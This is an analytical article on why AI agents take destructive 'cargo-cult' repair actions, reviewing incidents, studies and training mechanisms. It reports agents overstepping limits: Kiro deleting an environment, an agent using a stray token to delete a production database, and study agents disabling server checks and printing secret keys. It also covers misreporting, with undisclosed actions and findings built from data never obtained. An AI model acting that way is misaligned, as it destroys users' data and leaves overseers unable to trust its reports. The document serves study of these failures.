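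Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event briefly interrupted one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, also reports Amazon's statement that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

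| Disputed point | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What Kiro did | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | Not addressed in the rebuttal |
| Length of the interruption | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Cause | Engineers let an agent act without intervention | A misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool |
| A second outage involving AI | Yes, involving the Q Developer assistant | Not at AWS; a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon |

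The two explanations of the cause are compatible. Excessive permissions explain why the agent could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, though that doesn't show that a person would have chosen to. The company has since required a second person to review access to production systems.

Nobody outside Amazon can tell whether this was cargo-cult behaviour, because none of the three conditions can be checked. The first two depend on which fault Kiro was trying to repair and what it had read, and neither is public. Deleting and recreating an environment can be a sound repair if somebody has changed the live settings by hand and the stored template is still correct, because a rebuild then restores the right settings. An agent that had compared the live settings with the template would have had evidence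 for rebuilding. On the third condition, a 13-hour interruption suggests that the rebuild went badly, but it doesn't show whether Kiro declared it a success.

### PocketOS and the deleted database

In a better-documented case, PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. Its founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* within two days. He writes that the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that a credential, such as a password or key, didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

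To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the production data and its backups were lost. The next morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane helped the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

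Railway's account, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the command, the token and the immediate deletion. It differs from Crane's on two other points:

- **Whether the data was lost.** Crane wrote that the newest recoverable backup was three months old and that Railway couldn't say after 30 hours whether it could recover more. Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data and that it keeps separate disaster backups off site.
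- **Whether a safer token existed.** Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered narrower tokens, but its process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious.

Railway has since delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that customers can undo them. Before that, the documentation for this command warned that deletion was permanent. The warning was easy to find and could have stopped the agent. A Railway employee pointed it out in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* after another customer lost a volume on 13 April.

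#### The "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published the reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without verifying this or reading Railway's documentation. It also listed the rules it had broken.

The model wrote this reply by continuing its context, which would have included the rules, the deletion and a question that invited an admission. The reply is a plausible explanation composed afterwards, not evidence of the agent's motives. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* likewise advises caution because some details come from the chatbot. A full log could confirm some of the claims, such as whether the agent opened the documentation, but no log could confirm that it "guessed". Replit's agent was wrong even about something as simple as whether a rollback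 would work.

#### The three conditions

On Crane's account, the agent probably met the first condition, acting without evidence about the system's state. The standard set by Lin and colleagues would have required it to establish that the volume belonged to staging, that nothing else used it, and that its data existed elsewhere or had no value. A mismatched credential establishes none of these, and Crane doesn't mention the agent checking them. His post includes the command and the confession but not the complete log, so it isn't certain that the agent skipped these checks.

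It is unknown whether another reading would have changed the agent's choice. The confession implies that the agent would have stopped if it had known the volume held production data, but a confession can't support a claim about what the agent would have done. Rerunning the task with the volume clearly labelled "production" would test that claim.

The third condition is also unknown, because Crane doesn't report that the agent declared the mismatch fixed.

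The deletion may have been a habitual remedy, but this isn't clear. Some database packages set their password only when they first start on an empty volume, so programmers often fix a password mismatch on a test machine by deleting the volume and starting again, which works well when the data is disposable. Crane doesn't specify what kind of credential was involved, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

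### What agents do after a harmless error

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), a Cornell University study, examines how agents usually respond to obstacles, which two incidents can't show. It defines an accidental meltdown as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to a harmless error, with no attacker involved.

The researchers gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file, in isolated test systems that each produced one of seven errors. Four were local: a missing file, a missing software library, a file the agent wasn't allowed to read and a file that required administrator rights. The other three were a web page that didn't exist, a page without the requested details and a server that refused requests after receiving too many. The researchers tested four agent programs and eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

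In 1,244 of the 1,920 runs with an error (65%), the agent took at least one action that the study rated as medium or high severity. It disclosed only about half of these actions in its final report. Giving the model more time to reason didn't reduce these actions. A language model rated the actions and agreed with human experts on the type of behaviour in 96.5% of the cases they checked.

The study sorts the behaviours into 13 types in five groups. Adding up its counts for GPT-5, the model it tested most, gives these totals for 912 runs:

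| Group | Example | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the task | Searching unrelated folders or scanning a website | 341 |
| Weakening or evading security | Switching off the check of a server's identity | 314 |
| Contacting outsiders | Emailing a website's owner to ask for a file | 192 |
| Reaching or revealing private information | Printing secret keys | 151 |
| Misleading reports | Presenting findings from data it never obtained | 110 |

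None of the 13 types is a reset or a deletion, but this isn't evidence that agents avoid resets, because the tasks gave them little reason to try one. Most tasks were requests to read something, and wiping a database doesn't help an agent obtain a missing web page. The closest task to a repair was running a script that lacked a library. In 72 such runs with GPT-5, there were only six recorded behaviours of medium or high severity: three searches outside the task and three emails.

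The overall rate of 65% also depends heavily on which errors the study used. Going by its design, about 44% of the runs involved the web page that didn't exist.

The experiments are more informative about the first half of the PocketOS incident, when the agent hit an obstacle and went looking for a token. In one of Jha and colleagues' runs, an agent that couldn't read a protected file searched the machine and found it had administrator rights. It used them to print all the system's settings, which included the value it wanted and the researchers' OpenAI key.

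Another run is closer to the third condition for cargo-cult behaviour. The data file the agent had to analyse didn't exist, but a search URL returned an ordinary web page. The agent treated the page's code as a table, ran its analysis and reported the meaningless results as findings. Every command had returned something, and the agent took that as success.

### Developers' tests of destructive actions

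Developers test directly whether their models destroy data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes tasks in which testers placed a user's changes and data where the model might overwrite them.

| Result | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't overwrite the data | 88% | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Didn't overwrite it and completed the task | 44% | 44% | 37% | 32% |

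The second row matters because a model can avoid overwriting data by doing nothing. Sol, the strongest of the three new models, left the data intact in 83% of cases, but it both left the data intact and completed the task in only 44%. It therefore failed to complete the task correctly in nearly half of the cases where it left the data intact.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses a different test, in which models work in realistic office applications with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files. Each task has a safe solution. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and the newer Astra in none. When OpenAI added its usual instruction to ask the user before consequential actions, the rate was zero for all four models tested. Sol's failure rate was 17% in July's test and 2.9% in this one, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the chance that an agent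 will destroy data in real work.

To get closer to real work, OpenAI also used simulated tools to replay 54,218 past tasks from its own staff. It flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. This category includes both deleting cloud data without approval and disabling monitoring, and OpenAI doesn't report deletions separately. Astra's better record is harder to interpret because it showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol did, and the PocketOS incident began with such a search.

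Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If that is right, the model sometimes acts destructively despite knowing the rules, and repeating them may not prevent this. By September, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints.

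## How the habit could be learned from human text and demonstrations

Language models may learn cargo-cult restarts from what people write about broken systems. A note such as "cart service throwing errors, restarted it, fine now" records the symptom, the action and the outcome, but omits anything the engineer checked before restarting the service. A model trained on many such notes could learn to respond to errors with restarts without learning when a restart is appropriate.

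The argument has four premises:

1. Operational text, such as runbooks, incident reports and forum answers, records restarts more fully than the observations behind them.
2. A model trained on this text learns how often a restart follows a given symptom.
3. Without the observations, the model can't learn when a restart fits.
4. Later training doesn't fully correct this.

The evidence is strongest on the effect of missing observations, though most of it comes from games and simulations. It is weakest on what operational text contains. The evidence on later training is mixed.

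### What operational text leaves out

Engineers complain about gaps in their written instructions. *AutoTSG* (Shetty, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied more than 4,000 of Microsoft's troubleshooting guides, which are much like runbooks, and feedback from over 400 on-call engineers. The guides saved a lot of effort but were often incomplete. *FixItFlow* (2026) cites an internal study in which missing information was the most common problem with such guides, at 32%, ahead of broken links at 13% and incorrect instructions at 11%. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2025), D'Antonio and Xie asked the engineers behind a data reporting service at Amazon Web Services what was wrong with their runbook. The engineers mainly complained that it was too short, badly organised and too vague.

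None of these studies counts restarts, and the information missing from a guide isn't necessarily an observation to make before restarting. A guide is also incomplete if it lacks the name of the team to call.

Some guides also include the kind of check that the argument assumes is missing. *StepFly* (2025) describes one in which the engineer fills in 11 parameters of a 51-line query to find out which type of error is increasing. Another step in that guide depends on whether anyone has recently changed the code. D'Antonio and Xie's runbook has a page for every automatic alarm, with a way to verify the problem and notes on earlier incidents.

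Companies usually keep runbooks private, so a general-purpose model has probably learned more from public forum answers and incident reports, or from recorded runs of other agents, and these may be better places to look for the habit. A short forum answer seems likely to leave out more than a runbook does, but that is a guess. Someone could test it by sampling these texts and counting how many restarts come with a reading that justified them.

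### A hundred incidents without the thread dump

If half the write-ups about cart errors mention a restart next, a model trained to predict them will assign a 50% probability to a restart after "cart errors".

Suppose engineers deal with 100 incidents that have the same mix of causes as before: 50 hung processes, 20 memory leaks and 30 missing settings. Each time, they first take a thread dump, a list of what every part of the program is doing or waiting for, which shows whether the process has hung. They restart the service in the 50 hangs and use other remedies for the rest. Their write-ups mention the errors and the remedy but not the thread dump. A learner that matches the engineers' rate would do this in the next 100 incidents:

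| Cause | Incidents | Restarts by engineers | Restarts by the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hung process | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Memory leak | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Missing setting | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The learner restarts the service exactly as often as the engineers do, so it would look like a perfect imitation to anyone who compared only the totals. But it chooses without regard to the cause, so only 25 of its 50 restarts fit the cause, and it fails to restart the service for the other 25 hangs. A model that always chose the most likely remedy would also ignore the cause. It would restart the service in all 100 incidents, because a restart follows the errors more often than any other remedy does.

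A million more write-ups of the same kind wouldn't help, because the share of restarts would still be half. If the write-ups included the thread dump, the same learner could restart only for the 50 hangs.

The hang is a hidden confounder here, something that affects both the engineers' action and its result but doesn't appear in the learner's data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) lists imperfect logging as one reason a confounder can be missing from the data.

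The learner in the example is a worst case, because real write-ups contain other clues that can partly stand in for the thread dump, such as the exact error message or the time of the last code change. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) tested this in a simulation with a hidden factor. A model with the true causal structure had an advantage over one that only predicted sequences, but the advantage shrank by 48% as the visible data revealed more about the hidden factor.

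### Learning the wrong cue

A record can mislead a learner even if it includes the true reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to drive by copying a person's recorded actions. The camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the program may learn to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian steps out. On the road it then fails to brake, because the light won't come on until it does, and it drives worse than a program that can't see the dashboard.

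De Haan and colleagues reproduced this in two control tasks and three Atari games by also showing the learners the expert's previous action. The learners predicted the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly, but when acting on their own they needed many more demonstrations to do well, or never did. The researchers also cite an earlier driving simulation in which a program that knew the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one that didn't, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

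Something similar could happen with restarts. An engineer who has decided to restart the cart service may first silence its alerts to prevent false alarms. A model trained on such records might learn to restart the service whenever its alerts are silenced, even if a colleague silenced them for planned maintenance. A test on more records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, because restarts would follow silenced alerts there too.

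The learner has to act and see what happens. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act on different sets of cues, then tried out these sets and kept the one that earned the most reward. This took only tens of attempts in the two control tasks. They caution that they tested the solution only in fairly simple, artificial settings.

### Reporting a hang that nobody saw

An agent that acts without the expert's information may also draw false conclusions from its own action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this a delusion and explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Recordings of the expert show the chosen box and the prize, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on them has to pick a box at random. Because the chosen box always held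 the prize in the recordings, the model then predicts with certainty that its own box does too, although the true chance is one half.

In the cart example, engineers restart every hang and nothing else, so a restart by an engineer is proof of a hang. A restart that an agent chose at random proves nothing:

P(hang, given that an engineer restarted) = (1 × 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 100%

P(hang, given that the agent restarted at random) = 50%

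A language model that continues its own log as if an engineer had written it treats its own restart as evidence of what was wrong. After "restarted the cart service", the most likely continuation is an explanation that fits the engineers' restarts, such as "the process had hung". The agent then reports a hang it never observed, and in half of the cases the process had not hung.

Even a failed restart might not correct the mistake. In the earlier calculation, one failed restart cut the chance of a hang from 50% to 8%. A model that treats its own restart as an engineer's would still estimate the chance at 100%, because engineers restarted the service only for hangs in the examples it learned from. If they had also restarted it in one in ten of the other incidents, the estimate would be 45%, still high enough to make another restart look sensible.

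Ortega and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a model of an expert who plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert picks the best one in 60% of rounds. The researchers let the model play three games of 20 rounds without telling it which machine was best. When it treated its own past choices as evidence of which machine was best, it settled on a wrong one in two of the three games. In one of them, it picked the same wrong machine 19 times although it won only five rounds. When it learned only from the payouts, it found the best machine in all three games.

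The same reasoning applies to text. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess is now in the model's context and looks like something written by a person who knew the author, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

Neither paper tested this on a full-scale language model. Anthropic's review of everyday use found three cases of Claude inventing details it had never observed, but there is no evidence that they arose this way. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible if the observations give enough information about the hidden fact. An agent that has read the thread dump already knows whether the process has hung, so its own restart can hardly mislead it.

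### Whether later training corrects the mistake

Developers usually then train a model on its own attempts at tasks, and there is good evidence that this helps. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) replied to Ortega's team with a similar five-way choice over 2,000 rounds. In some versions, a learner trained only on recordings kept repeating its random first choice and was right a fifth of the time. Learners that accounted for having made the earlier choices themselves matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

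The proof requires that the learner can work out the hidden fact from the feedback and can recover from early mistakes. A useless restart of the cart service usually meets both conditions, but a reset that deletes the only copy of a database doesn't meet the second.

Douglas and colleagues trained a small model to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct position in every game. The correct positions of the other five changed, and only the experts in the training data knew them. Because the experts never set those five wrong, the model learned to expect success as soon as it had set them itself. After further training on its own games, a measure of this false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1% because it still didn't know the correct positions. An agent without a thread dump might likewise learn to stop reporting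 imaginary hangs without repairing the service more often.

Both results are evidence against the premise that the mistake survives later training, at least in small models and simple games. But some later training reintroduces the hidden information. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of a model acts as teacher and another as student. The teacher is given a hint, such as the solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's output without seeing the hint.

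*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language-model agents that do everyday tasks in nine simulated apps. The table shows the share of 168 standard test tasks that each model completed.

| Model | Before this training | Matching a teacher with hints | Learning from task results alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.4% | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% | 7.7% | 30.8% |
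| Gemma4-E4B | 14.6% | 0.7% | 33.9% |

One run shows how a student had copied the teacher's confidence without the information that justified it. The task was to find the most frequent artist among a user's music recommendations. With the hint, the teacher fetched the recommendations, counted the artists and submitted the answer in two steps. The trained student also took two steps without the hint, but it looked up playlists instead, declared the task complete before computing anything and submitted an answer that didn't exist.

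This is the closest known experiment to the proposed origin of cargo-cult restarts, although none of its tasks involved repairing a service. Developers could create the same problem by training a repair agent to copy a teacher that already knew which fault they had planted and so had no reason to inspect anything before acting.

The hidden information can be small. Su and colleagues examined runs in which hints let a model solve tasks it otherwise couldn't. In 78% of them, only one step depended heavily on the hint, and no run had more than three such steps. A write-up that omits one thread dump may therefore look complete but lack the only detail that matters.

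The hints did not cause this damage when the model could still see them during training and learned from its own results instead of copying a teacher. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B completed 31.6% of the tasks and Gemma4-E4B completed 38.6%.

Experiments in mathematics come closer to changing the training text itself. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write two sets of 800 correct answers, one without help and one with the solution in view. They trained a separate copy of the model on each set. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8%, the copy trained on unaided answers scored 51.0%, and the copy trained on answers written with the solution in view scored 20.2%.

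In a separate comparison on 100 problems, showing the model the full solution cut its use of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" from about 183 per answer to nine. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower scores to this loss of expressed doubt. But the answers written with the solution were also only about a sixth as long, so scores may have fallen simply because the model trained to copy them learned to do less work.

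*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found a similar drop after training models on their own reasoning with expressions of doubt suppressed. Some of those models also corrected themselves less often. If the same is true of repair work, write-ups that omit the engineer's mistakes could teach an agent not to reconsider a failed restart.

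Not every result fits this account. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) found that students could improve even when the teacher didn't have the correct solution, and that the solution to a different problem sometimes worked better. A change in scores after such training therefore doesn't show what the student learned from the hint. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), attributes the harm to the kind of hint rather than to self-distillation itself.

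### Stating a procedure and following it

Current models can usually explain that an operator should read a failing service's logs and check recent changes before choosing a remedy, so it seems odd to claim that they never learned when a restart is appropriate.

But models don't always do what they can describe. In experiments by Schmied and colleagues with ten buttons, the 27-billion-parameter model worked out the right choice in 89% of its written reasoning, yet models of that size settled early on the best button they had found. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on a game about competing businesses. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time but carried one out in only one of 135 cases. The newer GPT-5-mini did better, and under one set of instructions it acted correctly as often as it described the right strategy.

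*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of agents in a simple grid world, reports that reasoning before acting also narrows the gap. In its experiments, editing the written reasoning strongly changed which action a model preferred.

A model may have learned the careful procedure from textbooks and the quick restart from incident notes. It could then describe the careful procedure when asked about good practice, because the question resembles a textbook, but choose the quick restart when given a stream of alerts, because the alerts resemble incident notes. This is speculation, but presenting the same incident in both styles could test it.

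The objection still has some merit, because agents often do follow the procedure. In SREGym, they usually inspected the system at length before changing anything. If models learn from operational text to act without looking, something else in their training or instructions must have largely overridden that habit in those runs.

A test also has to distinguish an agent that doesn't know something from one that knows it but doesn't act on it. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) does this in simulated business decisions by comparing each agent with an ideal player given only the same information. For restarts, a fair test would compare the agent with an operator who sees the same readings.

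### Careful postmortems and short deadlines

Training text also includes postmortems, which explain how engineers found the cause of an incident. Suppose that 20 of the 100 cart write-ups included the thread dump, with the same mix of causes as the rest. A learner that copied the engineers' recorded steps would take a thread dump in 20 incidents and correctly restart in the ten that were hangs. In the other 80, it would restart 40 times at random and be right 20 times. In total, 30 of its 50 restarts would be right, up from 25.

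The gain is small, but the learner would now be able to interpret a thread dump. An instruction to take one every time could raise the figure to 50 out of 50 without retraining. If real models are in this position, they have learned from careful postmortems how to choose a fix based on diagnostic evidence, but they don't routinely collect that evidence.

Short deadlines and convenient tools could produce blind restarts even if agents hadn't learned the habit from training text. The runbook program in SRE-Marathon involves no learning, yet it restarts a service whenever it meets an unfamiliar alert. In the same benchmark, ReAct's repair rate fell sharply as the number of faults per run rose, and a difference in training can't explain the drop because the model was the same. Regardless of its training, an agent that has a restart command but no way to take a thread dump will restart without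 one.

To separate these explanations, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same incidents, keeping the thread dumps for one copy and replacing them with irrelevant text of equal length for the other. Both copies would then handle new incidents with the same tools, under short and long deadlines. If the training text matters, the copy trained without dumps should take fewer dumps before restarting, restart more services that haven't hung, and report more hangs that it never observed. If both copies check before restarting under long deadlines but not under short ones, the deadline is the better explanation.

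## How rewards can strengthen useless steps

After learning from human text, a model used in agents usually goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts many practice tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader often scores only the final outcome, such as whether the shop works. If an agent restarts the cart service for no reason, then finds the missing address and restores it, the restart gets as much credit as the repair. Working out how much each step contributed is known as the credit assignment problem.

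Rewards could make a model more likely to perform useless restarts, or fail to remove that habit if the model had already learned it. No known study has trained agents to repair services and then counted their useless restarts, so the evidence comes from studies of web searches, arithmetic, simulated shopping and pigeons.

### Eight attempts at one repair

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. Each attempt gets a number called its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages what the agent did. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give the formula:

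advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

The whole attempt shares one advantage, so every command in it gets the same push.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to repair the cart service's missing setting. Four succeed and receive a reward of 1, and four fail and receive 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. By chance, three of the successes and one of the failures include a useless restart.

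| Attempts | Advantage of each | Number with a restart | Push towards restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four successes | +1 | 3 | +3 |
| Four failures | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| All eight | | 4 | +2 |

The net push is +2, or 0.25 per attempt, although the restart repaired nothing. How much this push changes the agent depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses a simple update rule for a simulated agent with a fixed list of actions. Under that rule, with a learning rate of 0.2 and only two options, to restart or not, the chance of a restart would rise from 50% to 52.5%.

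### Why chance alone rarely creates a habit

In the next group of eight, the coincidence may go the other way. If restarts have no effect and four of the eight attempts include one, there are 70 equally likely ways to distribute them. In 17 of these, more restarts fall among the successes, in 17 more fall among the failures, and in 36 the numbers are equal, so the average push toward restarting is zero. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that the average advantage is also zero when a coin toss decides the rewards.

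Over 100 such groups, the chance pushes would typically add up to about 15 in one direction or the other. If restarts really accompanied success as often as they did in the table, the total would be 200. Over 10,000 groups, the totals would be about 150 from chance and 20,000 from a real association. Chance is therefore most likely to leave the agent with a habit when training is short and the agent makes few attempts at each kind of fault.

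Because the average push is zero, training also doesn't remove a useless restart. A model that learned the restart from incident notes could keep it if the restart doesn't lower the score. Even a harmful restart can remain if all eight attempts include it. If four succeed and four fail, the pushes cancel exactly, because the group has no attempt without a restart for comparison.

Experiments with random rewards suggest that noise may also do some harm. *Spurious Rewards* reports that random rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score on a standard test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The paper attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, which limits how far one update can change the model and, according to the paper, can amplify behaviour that was already common. Chen, Li and colleagues dispute that clipping explains the higher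 scores but agree that it makes a model's output less varied. On either account, random rewards might make an agent that already restarts often do so more often, though neither group tested agents that operate software.

### Restarts that accompany a useful step

Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for a habit that spreads because it tends to appear in successful attempts. They describe it with an equation that biologists use for natural selection:

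change in how common the habit is = Cov(w, s)

Here *s* is 1 if an attempt contains the restart and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the attempt's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance, Cov, is positive if attempts with a restart gained more probability than attempts without one. The equation doesn't depend on whether the restart caused the success.

For example, when an agent restores the cart service's missing address, Kubernetes replaces the pods itself, so an extra restart command adds nothing. Suppose four of eight attempts restore the address, run the extra restart and succeed. Two others only restart, two do neither, and all four of these fail. If each success adds 1 to the score of every step it includes and each failure subtracts 1, restoring the address scores +4 and restarting scores 4 − 2 = +2. The two failed restarts weaken the reinforcement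 of restarting but don't cancel it. Only attempts that restore the address without the extra restart, or more failures that include a restart, could cancel it.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a 500-million-parameter model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with a user's hint, and only correct answers earned a reward. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test, while models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time did not. A hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess among four options, so the models picked up the habit only where following hints had helped.

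Superficial cues can also trigger a useless action. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which usually called for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually called for running code. In one version, every factual question began with a tag that looked like a web index entry. When the researchers put the same tag on school arithmetic problems, for which a search is useless, the agent searched on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without the tag.

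Yang, Zhang and colleagues found no such link when they put code-related tags on the mathematics problems. The agent had improved at factual questions during training but hardly at mathematics, and they suggest that an agent learns a false cue only once it can use the tool well. If so, an agent that has become good at fixing hung processes might learn to restart a service whenever an alert uses the wording that accompanied hangs during training.

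### Rewards that favour restarting

A restart can also become a habit because it actually raises the score. An agent that restarts every service before investigating will fix some hangs. If the score ignores failed customer requests, the agent loses no points for these restarts unless they destroy evidence it needs.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) found signs that rewarding correct answers can encourage unnecessary tool calls. On school maths problems that the models could usually solve without tools, four models trained with such rewards averaged 1.42 tool calls per problem, compared with 0.86 for six general-purpose open models. The two groups contained different models, so the gap could have other causes. Better evidence comes from changing the reward to count efficiency as well, which cut tool calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in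 a 32-billion-parameter one, without a loss of accuracy.

If an agent practises only on hung processes, its best policy is to restart them without investigating, and it will carry that policy over to real services where it isn't the best one. Training on ITBench's repair problems could have a similar effect, because a loop of restarts passes some of them.

A grader may also test the shop too early. Suppose the cart service has a memory leak, and four of eight attempts restart it. In the other four, the agent tries to correct the code. Two of these succeed, and two run out of time and change nothing. The GRPO formula gives opposite results depending on when the grader looks:

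| Time of the test | Restarts that pass | Code corrections that pass | Push towards restarting | Push towards correcting the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes later | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | +2.3 | −2.3 |
| After the leak has refilled the memory | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | −2.3 | +2.3 |

The early test discourages the only action that removes the fault. More practice wouldn't help, because each new group would discourage that action again.

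### Telling superstition from a bad reward

Superstition here means that an action becomes more common although it had no effect on the reward. An agent that restarts the leaking service to pass the five-minute test has correctly learned a badly designed reward. This isn't superstition, because the restart earns the reward.

Replaying an attempt without the restart can show whether the restart contributed to the reward. If the score stays the same, the restart was useless and was credited by coincidence or because of the steps around it. If the score falls, the restart did contribute, and the developers need to change the grader or the faults the agent practises on.

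*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) contains a clear case of a reward that directly favours an action. The experimenters added a bonus of 0.1 when the model answered correctly and had also called an image-cropping tool. With the bonus, tool calls rose substantially.

Rewards may also explain why coding agents tend to add fallbacks, which are simpler methods that take over if the first one fails. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke describes asking an agent to group wiki pages by topic with a particular algorithm. If the agent adds a fallback, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, the user may not notice that the requested algorithm never worked. Goedecke's "best guess" is that code with fallbacks succeeds more often in training, so rewards encourage it.

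No experiment supports this conjecture, and Goedecke allows that hidden instructions from the developer could be responsible instead. If the conjecture is right, fallbacks are another example of correct learning, because they did help the code pass.

### Skinner's pigeons

The best-known experiment on superstition is the one Skinner reported in 1948 in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. A clock delivered food to hungry pigeons at regular intervals, whatever the birds were doing. Six of eight developed a clear ritual. One turned anticlockwise between deliveries, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. When Skinner stopped the food for a bird that hopped from side to side, it hopped more than 10,000 times before the hopping nearly stopped.

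Skinner attributed the rituals to accidental reward. If a bird happens to be turning when food arrives, it turns more often, so it is likely to be turning when food next arrives. This resembles the eight-attempt example, in which a restart received credit because it was part of a successful attempt.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated Skinner's procedure and recorded what the birds did in each second between food deliveries. Activities such as turning or flapping came mostly soon after food, so they rarely coincided with the next delivery. All four birds that received food regardless of their behaviour eventually settled on pecking the wall around the food opening just before each delivery. Three of them had at first mostly held their heads in the opening, the act that most often coincided with food. According to Skinner's explanation, this act should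 have grown stronger, but pecking replaced it. Pigeons naturally peck at food, so the final behaviour seems to have come more from the birds' existing tendencies than from accidental rewards.

Later research mostly supports Staddon and Simmelhag. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) reviewed it in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* and concluded that the laboratory evidence doesn't support accidental reward as the explanation. In one of the studies they cite, only three of 20 students developed consistent superstitious behaviour.

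Another study in the review describes behaviour closer to an unnecessary restart. People could press two buttons, and most pressed both, though only one ever earned a reward. They stopped pressing the useless button when the experimenters added a delay between switching buttons and earning a reward. Ingvarsson and Fernandez doubt that accidental reward explains even this result.

Skinner's explanation fits GRPO better than it fits pigeons, because GRPO does strengthen whatever preceded a reward. But GRPO also compares attempts at the same task. If the reward arrives regardless of behaviour, as the pigeons' food did, all eight attempts earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. The pigeons are therefore weak evidence about how agents acquire a habit, but they are a good reason to check whether a model already restarted services before reward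 training.

### Giving credit to single steps

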